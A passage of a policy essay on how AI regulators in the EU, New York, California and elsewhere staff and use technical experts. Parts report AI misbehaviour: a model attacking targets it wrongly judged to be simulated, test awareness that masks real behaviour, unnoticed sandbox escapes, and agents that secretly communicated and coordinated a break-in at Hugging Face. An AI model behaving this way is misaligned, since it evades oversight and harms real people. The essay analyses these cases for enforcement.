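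*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, and recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

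This largely defeats the company's excuse. A model is dangerous if it is quick to conclude that real people are simulated. The incident is also a warning for the AI Office, which could hurt outsiders if it contained a test badly. It would then have to explain to a company under investigation why its testing was less safe than the company's.

A good result is harder to use, but the access rules let an engineer check how reliable it is. If she can change the model's internal state, she could run the same scenarios twice, once normally and once with the signals for "this is a test" suppressed. If misbehaviour rose from 2% to 15%, the company could no longer rely on that result. It would object that interfering with a model's internals can make the model behave oddly for unrelated reasons. The engineer would therefore need to show that misbehaviour stayed at about 2% when she suppressed other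 signals of similar strength. She couldn't do this through an ordinary programming interface.

Another result in the same AISI report depends heavily on whether refusals are counted. In a simulated environment with weak defences, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to break out succeeded without triggering an alarm, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. AISI left out runs in which the model refused to try, and these made up 64% of all its runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakly defended environment, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there.

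Both numbers are fair. The 45% is better evidence of what the model can do, and the 16% is better evidence of what it does when asked. The company could add that AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't buy. A case team would have to decide which number it needed before running the test, because if it decided afterwards, it would look as if it had picked the more damaging one.

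Test awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is unlikely to prove an infringement by itself, because the Act doesn't forbid it. But a company that signed the Code of Practice promised to reduce the chance that test awareness makes its model underperform, and every provider of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods. If a company knew that its model showed signs of test awareness in nearly every test, never measured the effect, and still cited the good results as its reason for releasing the model, the Commission would have a fairly strong argument that the evaluation was inadequate.

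### Teams inside the laboratories

Some of these difficulties would shrink if the testers worked inside the company for months. They could see ordinary internal use as well as staged tests, and talk to the people who trained the model.

In October 2026, Hungary proposed a similar power for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts (Bede 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). The plan would have let the experts take part while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess its risks, and slow or stop development if they judged it too risky. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, said that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

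By then, two companies had begun to give outside evaluators access by agreement. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

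Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. The comparison describes their access well, but bank examiners work for the authority that supervises the bank, and the bank can't remove them. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it. They can pressure Anthropic by publishing an embarrassing report, but they can't order the company to do anything.

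The Hungarian team would have both the access and the power, but it would probably need a new law. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a particular model for a stated purpose, but doesn't provide for officials to stay indefinitely. Stopping the development of a model that isn't on the market would also conflict with the exclusion for research and testing before release. A permanent team could also become too close to the company. After a year among its staff, an official may find it hard to recommend stopping a project they have worked hard on.

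The AI Office has started with a more modest step. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. In these evaluations, as the call defines them, qualified independent outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office wants advice on whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, how long they should stay, who should grade their qualifications, and when a company may censor or delay their reports. The call also raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, which would help prevent evaluators from becoming too close to the companies they evaluate.

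These details will decide how useful embedded evaluators are to an enforcer. Their contract with the company would count against them if the Commission wanted to appoint them to test the same company's model under Article 92. The Commission can still read their published reports and then demand the underlying records from the company. To help with such requests, a report should mark every redaction and explain whether the missing material affects the conclusion, as the Commission suggests. The marked redactions would at least give the Commission's engineers something specific to ask for.

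## Technical staff in the EU's national authorities

National market surveillance authorities, not the AI Office, oversee most of the AI that Europeans encounter at work, in a hospital or at a bank. These authorities enforce the AI Act's bans and its transparency rules for most chatbots and deepfakes. From December 2027 they will also enforce the postponed rules for high-risk systems.

Certification, unlike market surveillance, takes place before a product goes on sale. For some high-risk systems, a notified body (usually a private audit company) must first confirm that the system meets the requirements, and a separate notifying authority decides which companies are competent to do this. The *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) lists an exception for some systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where a market surveillance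 authority must be able to act as the notified body. Its engineers might then have to investigate a system they had certified themselves, which would put them in a difficult position if they had missed a problem.

### Checking a product instead of a model

National inspectors usually know what an AI system is for and have to find out whether it does that job accurately, safely and without discriminating, while engineers at the AI Office examine what a model could do, whoever uses it. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities can monitor systems remotely, see a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties.

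Suppose a program ranks job applicants, and a man of 58 complains that it never shortlists anyone his age. An inspector could write 300 pairs of CVs that differ only in the date of birth and run them through the program. If it ranks the older applicant lower in 180 pairs and higher in 120, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. She would then look for the cause, perhaps in training data that recorded the choices of managers who preferred younger people. If the company deletes dates of birth, she would have to test again, because the year somebody left school reveals their age almost as well.

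Inspecting software that looks for strokes in brain scans requires different knowledge. A company might report that its product finds 95% of strokes, based on tests at three university hospitals. An inspector who knows hospitals would ask how well it works at smaller ones with older scanners. If it finds only 85% there, it misses 15 strokes in every hundred instead of five. How much that matters depends on whether doctors use the software as a second opinion or let it decide which scans they read first.

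Both inspectors need to know statistics and how people use the product, which the provider's documentation may describe badly. They don't need to have trained a frontier model.

Until the high-risk rules apply, national authorities will mostly deal with banned systems and missing labels. Pamela Krzypkowska, then the candidate to chair Poland's new regulator, told a Senate hearing that she would first inspect systems that assess emotions at work, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). She also planned to inspect apps that "undress" people in photographs and tools that produce child sexual abuse material, which the Act has banned since 2 December.

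These cases require technical work too. A call-centre program that scores how "engaged" employees sound may in fact be assessing their emotions, so an inspector has to find out what its developer trained it to predict. She can test an undressing app on an artificial picture of an adult, but trying to produce child abuse material is generally a crime, so to check whether an app can generate it she would have to rely on evidence such as the training data and the filters.

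### What Article 70 requires

*Article 70*, published on the European Commission's website, requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The authorities must have enough staff "permanently available" who thoroughly understand AI, data processing, cybersecurity, the protection of personal data, fundamental rights, and risks to health and safety. These staff must also know the existing standards and legal requirements. Member states must review their authorities' needs every year.

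On paper, this duty is stronger than the AI Office's, because the requirement for specialists is in an operative article rather than a recital. "Permanently available" doesn't have to mean permanent contracts, though. An authority could arguably comply by employing engineers for a year at a time if it always replaced them promptly, but it would struggle to argue that hiring a consultant whenever a case came up was enough.

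It is less clear whether each authority must have all this expertise or a state's authorities can share it. The article's wording, "the national competent authorities", is plural and fits both readings. The article lists seven fields if standards and legal requirements count as one. If each authority must cover them all, a country with 14 authorities would have to fill 98 places, which would take 49 people if each specialist covered two fields. If the authorities can pool their experts, a shared team of ten might be enough.

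The duty is also hard to enforce. The article sets no minimum number of staff, and each state assesses whether its own resources are adequate. States had to send the Commission a first report by 2 August 2025 and must send another every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where representatives of the same states discuss them and may make recommendations. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that names no authority, but it would be much harder to bring a case against a state that names one and gives it only two engineers.

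### How many states have an authority

States also had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced any authorities.

By early 2026 only nine of the EU's 27 member states had officially designated their national AI authorities, according to interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), which used tracking data from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ten more had drafts or proposals, and eight had announced nothing. A European Parliament briefing reported that by March eight states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. The Commission's list in April also had eight entries, but three of those designations (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) were still awaiting final adoption.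 France, Germany and the Netherlands had no entry.

Several states caught up that summer. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). Poland published its law on 27 July (Dziennik Ustaw, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, 2026). Both laws came after the earlier count, so at least eleven states had probably designated authorities by late 2026. The real number is probably higher, since other states also had drafts at the start of the year.

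B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August. Danes had new rights to know when they were dealing with AI, but no national authority to complain to.

Designation is a poor measure of capacity, because a government can add AI to the duties of a dozen existing regulators without hiring anyone.

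### Comparing the designs

Of the 19 states with a designated or proposed model in early 2026, 17 divided the work among several authorities. The numbers below are from the interface brief.

| State | Market surveillance authorities | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 | A new commission, with staff in the digital ministry |
| Lithuania | 1 | The existing communications regulator |
| Germany | 2 | The Bundesnetzagentur, an existing regulator of networks such as telecoms, has the central role |
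| Spain | 7 | A new agency, AESIA, alongside bodies such as the central bank |
| Ireland | 13 | Existing regulators, with a new AI Office to coordinate them |
| France | 14 (planned) | Existing regulators |

Poland's design is the best documented, partly because two ministries argued about its cost. In September 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs proposed an independent body with its own bureau, 100 staff by 2027 and 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years. It argued that Poland had few AI specialists and that separate regulators would compete to hire them. The Ministry of Finance replied that the AI Act didn't require a new agency. It suggested a unit inside the digital ministry, and later one inside the telecoms regulator.

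The compromise draft of February 2026 kept the new regulator, known by its Polish acronym KRiBSI, but moved its staff into the digital ministry. The forecast fell to 70 staff by 2027 and 278 million złoty (about €65 million) over ten years. The annual budget per employee, which has to cover offices and software as well as salaries, also fell, from about €102,000 to €89,000.

The move also affects recruitment. An earlier draft gave KRiBSI's chair sole authority over the unit's personnel, but the February draft left it with the ministry's director general, who would only "cooperate" with the chair. Whoever leads an investigation may therefore not have the final say on which engineers the unit hires. The move also means that the staff who check AI systems work for a ministry with its own AI policies. The draft guaranteed their independence in supervisory work, but they may still find it hard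 to refuse requests from the people who decide on their promotion.

Krzypkowska herself is a computer scientist. She worked at Microsoft and then at the digital ministry, and was the only formal candidate for the post, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *To jedyna kandydatka na szefową komisji ds. AI. Pracowała m.in. w Microsofcie* (2026). Parliament appointed her on 18 September (Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm*, 2026). Twelve days later, Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reported that the first complaints were arriving. KRiBSI has since held its first meeting, opened its online services and invited applications for its Social Council, a panel of 9 to 15 unpaid outside experts. The council can supply knowledge the staff lack, but its opinions don't bind the regulator.

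Spain began much earlier, creating AESIA in 2023, and the agency had about 30 staff by mid-2025. Poland's planned 70 is only a forecast, although the interface brief compares it favourably with the number already working at AESIA. AESIA also shares market surveillance with six other bodies, while Poland's KRiBSI has to cover every sector.

Ireland named 13 existing authorities in September 2025 and set up its AI Office at the end of July 2026, with Paul Byrne as its first chief executive. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) includes giving the other authorities central access to technical expertise among the office's tasks. Under the plans that interface described, the office would have no market surveillance powers of its own. An engineer there could still be a regulator's technical staff in the full sense. If she examines a hiring tool for another authority, and that authority's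 procedure relies on her finding when it decides whether to act, it matters little which of the two pays her.

France's staffing would be hard to compare with Poland's even with a complete headcount. An inspector at a financial regulator may spend one day a week on AI and the rest on ordinary banking, so a total for 14 bodies would depend heavily on who counted as AI staff. The same problem arises in Germany, where the Bundesnetzagentur already had plenty of other work. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) thought the agency had a suitably broad remit but might lack AI-specific expertise.

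### A small state and a large company

Suppose a country of about a million people has three engineers in its market surveillance authority. A large company sells a recruitment system throughout the EU that reads CVs, scores recorded interviews and recommends whom to invite. The system runs on another company's language model, so the national authority, not the AI Office, is responsible for it. Several older applicants complain.

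The company's records show that the system has assessed 600 people in the country. It recommended 100 of the 500 applicants under 50 (20%) and 14 of the 100 aged 50 or over (14%). Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The engineers can calculate this in an afternoon, but more skilled engineers couldn't make the evidence stronger, because the country has too few applicants.

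A joint investigation could solve this. National authorities can propose one with the Commission, and the investigators could ask the company for records from many countries. With ten times as many applicants and the same proportions, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 100,000 times. The investigators would still have to compare people who applied for similar jobs, since older applicants might be applying for more competitive ones.

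Joint work would be harder if the cause lay in the language model. The national authority has to cooperate with the AI Office, which supervises the model's provider. According to interface, as of early 2026 there was no clear guidance on how the two would handle joint investigations or requests for information in such cases. Other states may also have different priorities, or no authority yet to take part.

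Next the engineers want to test the interview scoring. They can easily change a date of birth on a CV, but producing hundreds of interviews that differ only in the speaker's age is much harder. A shared laboratory would help. The AI Act provides for EU testing support structures that can run tests and give national authorities technical advice. Such a laboratory could have software for creating artificial interviews, the computing power to process them, and a method it had already used on similar products.

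The company may have tested its speech recognition thoroughly in English and German but hardly at all in the country's own language, which has a million speakers. If the software misunderstands people with a rural accent, they will get lower interview scores, and inspectors in Paris or Berlin are unlikely to notice. The small authority would have to find local speakers and ask employers whether they ever invite a candidate against the system's recommendation.

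An engineer seconded from a larger authority could design the test and train her hosts. But she probably wouldn't speak the language, she would leave after some months, and her own authority may be short of engineers too. Secondments also take people away from small states. The AI Office looked for seconded technology specialists in national administrations in 2024. A team of three engineers that lends one for a year loses a third of its engineers for that time, although she may come back with skills she can teach the other two.

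A regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test AI before selling it, could give the team more practice. Every state must have at least one, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a state may join an existing sandbox or set one up jointly with others. Participation is voluntary, so sandboxes are little use for investigating a company that doesn't want to be investigated.

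The small authority can borrow nearly everything it needs, but it remains responsible for the decision. If it orders the company to change the system, it has to inform the Commission and every other member state, which could damage the company's sales across the EU. The company is therefore likely to fight the order hard, and one of the three engineers may have to explain in a national court why she trusted a laboratory in another country. She would probably do better to learn to specify and criticise other people's tests than to try to build her own laboratory.

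### Specialists in every regulator or one team

The argument for putting AI specialists in each sector's regulator is that most of the difficult questions in these cases are about the sector. Novelli and colleagues point out that banks have used machine learning for decades and that banking authorities have a lot of experience testing the banks' models. A new AI authority would have to learn about banking, medicine, schools and policing at the same time. Króliński (2026), in *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, a short version of the interface brief, calls Poland's choice a gamble for this reason.

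Norway's experience with financial supervision supports the argument. According to research that interface cites, Norway lost more in specialist knowledge than it gained in consistency when it assigned the same examiners to both banks and insurers. Banking and insurance have much more in common than medical scans and job applications do.

The main argument for a single team is that good AI engineers are scarce. If a country can hire only 14, sending one to each of 14 regulators leaves each engineer without a colleague who can check their work, and a regulator loses all its technical expertise when its engineer resigns. A single team can keep several people who understand the same methods, buy its testing software once, and interpret the Act the same way for every industry. It may also be easier to recruit for, because engineers generally like to work with other engineers.

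Novelli and colleagues also warned that setting up a new agency takes a long time. Poland's regulator started work more than a year after the deadline for designating one, but this is weak evidence against Poland's design, because Denmark and Germany also missed the deadline, and Germany was using an existing regulator.

Novelli and colleagues preferred a compromise in which an existing authority houses a "competence center", where AI experts from different backgrounds form a team for a particular case. Poland has tried to combine the two approaches differently, by having representatives of the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators sit on KRiBSI and take part in its decisions. That helps when a case concerns a bank, but none of the four is a medical or labour regulator, and someone who joins only for the decision may be too late to improve the test.

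The Norwegian result is a reason not to make every examiner handle every sector, but a pooled team doesn't have to work that way. If it has 70 people, some can work mostly on medical products and others mostly on recruitment. A team of three is too small to specialise like this, so small states have the strongest reason to pool their engineers but also the most to lose from pooling. They should probably leave each case with the regulator that knows the sector and lend it an engineer from the start.

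Ireland's arrangement comes closest to this. Its weakness is that the AI Office provides expertise to other authorities "as required", and an inspector who doesn't realise that a company's test is poor won't know to ask for help.

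## Regulators outside the EU: New York, California and others

New York will start enforcing its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those changes in March 2026. The changes brought the Act into line with SB 53, California's law on frontier models, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

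The New York and California laws are disclosure laws. They require a company to describe how it handles risk, follow its own description and report what goes wrong, but neither sets a level of risk that a model must stay below. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and most of their duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

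Article 92 of the AI Act lets officials test a model, but neither state law does. The states' enforcers therefore need people who can tell whether someone else ran a large evaluation properly more than they need people who can run one.

### What New York's enforcers have to judge

New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A violation is simple to prove if the company promised to test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons and skipped one. It is harder to prove if the company promised "meaningful" outside testing and gave an outside firm two days with the model, because somebody has to know what a good tester can find in that time.

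The amended law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large developer to describe in detail how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but lets the company choose the thresholds. A company that promises little therefore has few commitments it could break. An AI Office engineer can at least object that a signatory's risk tier isn't "appropriate", whereas an engineer in New York would have to find a missing description or a misleading statement.

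Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

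The hypothetical company that counted 22 refusals as failures in its hacking test might face no legal trouble in New York, because the definition doesn't clearly cover help for a human hacker. If it had made the same mistake in a biological weapons test, the state's lawyers would need an expert to explain why a competent tester wouldn't count refusals as failures.

The law firm Davis Polk points out that liability for breaking these rules falls on large developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must still report incidents, but it apparently faces no fine for failing to do so.

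### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would count

New York's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower than the list in the EU's Code of Practice. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises also counts. The only other case is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

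*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Most were copies of an internal research model, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and coordinated the attack.

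Nobody seems to have died, and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars, so the incident could count only as deception. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it was measuring hacking and not trying to provoke deception. But agents can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone. An engineer would have to read the agents' messages and logs to see whether they hid what they were doing, then judge whether any deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI could conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report, even though the incident looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the European Code.

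New York avoids the European argument about testing before release because it requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. Narayan argues that some of the most consequential risks may appear during internal use, because companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

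If ten companies register, the state will receive about 40 summaries a year. One or two specialists could read that many carefully, but a summary mostly contains the company's conclusions. The incident form provides even less information. The law requires it to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Those four answers would not be enough to judge the Hugging Face case.

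The state can fix this without a new law because it has the authority to require additional reports, including after an incident. A good first job for an engineer in New York would be to write a better form, with questions as precise as those in a good request for information.

### DIGIT and its first employee

These reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. Hochul originally proposed DIGIT to coordinate the state's work on online safety, including social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. If DIGIT keeps that wider role, frontier models will take up only part of its time.

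On 21 September 2026 Hochul named Marc Gilman as DIGIT's deputy director and first full-time employee. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company. He also teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. He is to oversee the introduction of the RAISE Act. The office will also produce annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law.

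This background suits the first few months, when DIGIT has to write rules, build a registration system and answer companies' questions. It is less useful for deciding whether an agent deceived its developer. Gilman may have learned a good deal about AI systems at Theta Lake, but a compliance lawyer would normally want an engineer's help with that kind of question. The state does not appear to have announced how many people DIGIT will employ or how many will have technical training. Gilman's appointment left just over three months to hire them before the law takes effect.

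DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January, giving their business names, addresses, main owners and contacts. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register. Staff can check the forms without engineering skills, but they might need those skills to find a company that should have registered, because they would have to estimate whether its training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, had passed 10²⁶ operations.

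DFS does have relevant experience in cybersecurity regulation, where Davis Wright Tremaine credits it with almost a decade at the forefront. DFS's cybersecurity rules give banks 72 hours to report certain incidents, the same time limit as in the RAISE Act. Its staff are therefore used to getting a short notice and deciding what to ask next, though they haven't had to ask about a model's behaviour before.

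### The attorney general's unit

DIGIT can write rules and fine companies that don't register or pay their fees, but only the attorney general can go to court when a company fails to report an incident or follow its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The European maximum, as a percentage, is 3% of turnover, which would be $15 million for the smallest company that counts as large.

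Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit for this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), on 17 November. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations across her office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It will also help enforce laws on chatbots and suicide, on chatbot features that could harm children, and on intimate images made or altered with AI. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit. EconoTimes reported that it was still hiring.

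The two people New York has named to lead this work both come from legal jobs. That doesn't show the state will neglect engineers, since managers are often appointed first. But ASSET's technical staff will be in demand for every investigation that involves software, and a case about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself will usually seem more urgent than a vague sentence in a safety framework.

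The split also creates a hard case for the definition of technical staff. Suppose a DIGIT engineer finds the company's explanation in an incident report implausible, and DIGIT passes the report to the attorney general, who sues. DIGIT can't bring the case itself, but the law requires it to consider sending reports to the attorney general where appropriate. Her judgement is a planned step towards a binding decision, so she meets the definition. But if ASSET has no engineer of its own, its lawyers may have to hire an expert witness to defend her conclusion in court.

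### A state job and a Commission job

New York's constitution requires the state to appoint civil servants by merit and fitness, using competitive examinations where practicable. Some posts are exempt from examination. Like the European Commission, the state assigns most jobs to pay grades, so its DIGIT office can't simply match an AI company's offer.

The terms of employment differ more than the pay system does. An engineer with a permanent post in New York needs no second language and has no six-year limit, so the state can keep someone who has spent years learning how five companies test their models. The state generally can't reserve ordinary civil service jobs for citizens, because the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that did so (*Sugarman v. Dougall*, 1973), though the state may still require citizenship for some policymaking posts. Employees do need the right to work in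 the United States, so a British evaluator whom the AI Office couldn't hire could work for DIGIT if she already had that right.

New York's rules on leaving are stricter than the Commission's in one respect. For two years, a former state employee may not appear before their old agency or take pay for work on a matter before it. They may never work on a matter they were directly concerned with while employed there. The Commission decides more case by case, and its standard lobbying ban applies only to former senior officials. An engineer leaving DIGIT could join a developer but couldn't immediately prepare its filings to DFS.

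Politics makes the job less secure than these rules suggest. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets. An engineer might reasonably hesitate to join an office if a court could suspend the law it enforces within the first year.

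### Making developers pay

Large developers must pay a proportional share of DIGIT's operating expenses. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and a trivial amount for Google. DFS already funds its supervision of banks and insurers by charging them.

The main advantage of funding a state regulator through fees is that engineers' salaries don't have to compete with schools and roads in the state budget. By contrast, the AI Office's planned recruitment for 2027 depends on the EU budget. The EU charges the largest online platforms a fee under its Digital Services Act, but the AI Act imposes no general fee on model providers.

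DIGIT is funded by companies, but a large developer has little leverage over it because the developer can avoid it only by not developing, deploying or operating frontier models in New York. If companies could choose their regulator, the pressure to please them would be a serious problem. Developers may still object to the cost whenever the office wants to hire another engineer.

A more practical problem is that the fee covers the costs of DIGIT, while ASSET is part of the attorney general's office. Developers may fund a well-staffed office that reads reports, while the unit that has to prove the cases relies on the state budget. The fee also doesn't exempt DIGIT from the state's pay grades, so it can fund more engineers more easily than higher salaries.

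### California's emergency office

Incident reports in California go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review companies' reports but doesn't specify who should read them or what training the readers need. It is unclear who reads them in practice. The office runs the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose analysts would be well suited to reading a report about stolen model weights. They might struggle more with a report that a model had hidden its reasoning from a monitor, because ordinary network intrusions involve nothing closely similar.

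An emergency office is well placed to receive a warning that a model is attacking hospitals right now. But a report that can arrive two weeks late is mainly useful for spotting patterns, such as several companies having trouble with the same kind of agent, and the office needs somebody who knows the research to do that. The office also can't easily demand better information. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California did not give it New York's broad power to write rules.

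California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which could partly make up for weak reports, since an employee who helped run the test can explain what the company left out. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, but Spangler reported that James's office publicised a portal in September for technology workers who know about dangerous and possibly illegal AI development.

StateScoop also reported on a survey by the states' chief information officers, which found that at least 46 states had identified someone to direct AI initiatives. Three quarters of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. These officials mostly manage their state government's own use of AI and are not regulators. But the survey suggests that a state attorney general who needs an AI engineer will have trouble borrowing one from another department.

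### Judging the auditors in Illinois

A similar law in Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a system for independent audits of AI models. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second law in New York under which auditors would need a state licence.

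A state that relies on outside firms to audit AI companies still has to know whether those firms did the technical work well, so audits may not remove its need for engineers. Some of this is ordinary audit supervision. A good financial examiner could check who chose and paid the auditor, whether the auditor also sells the company other services, and whether it selected the records it examined or accepted a selection made for it.

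An auditor could, though, confirm that a company followed its safety framework exactly, even if the framework prescribes a weak test. The audit would be accurate, but it would give the state no reason to believe the model is safe. As with the Commission's contractors, an official who couldn't design a safety test herself would probably miss the problem.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of listed companies by selecting some of each firm's audits and reviewing the working papers. An AI regulator could inspect AI auditors in the same way with perhaps three experienced evaluators, if it had the right to see the papers. If the state licensed auditors, it would need the same skills earlier, because it would have to decide which firms were competent before any of them had a record. It would also have to find experienced firms independent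 of the developers.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of their largest AI systems, and to send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The decree that implements the Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as New York and California do. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations.

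Ministry officials therefore have to judge risk assessments much like those the AI Office receives. They can get help from South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024 inside a public research institute. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that disagrees with the ministry's engineers has little to fear from a fine, although a public order to correct something could hurt it more.

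Under China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before release. In 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, later the basis for a national standard, that set numerical pass marks. The company needed at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

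Numerical targets like these are attractive because an official can check them without knowing how a language model works. The European Code's drafters tried some and dropped them. Somebody still has to judge which answers are acceptable, and because much of the list concerns political content, such as incitement to overthrow the state, whoever does so needs to know the censorship rules better than machine learning. The pass mark is also imprecise, since a model with a true rate of 89% would pass a random sample of 1,000 about one time in six.

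### The federal centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models but isn't a regulator. It develops testing methods and examines models that companies agree to share, but it can't order a company to hand over a model or change one. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

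In April 2026 Collin Burns lost his job as the centre's director less than a week after getting it. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months, as *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

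Burns's case oddly reverses the usual worry about hiring from industry. Experience at a leading developer apparently disqualified Burns in Washington because the government disliked that developer. That would be a discouraging precedent for any Anthropic engineer considering public service.

The centre has $10 million a year, about one eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute. It has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money. StateScoop reported that a draft bill in Congress would give the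 centre $100 million a year, but nobody had formally introduced the bill by mid-November.

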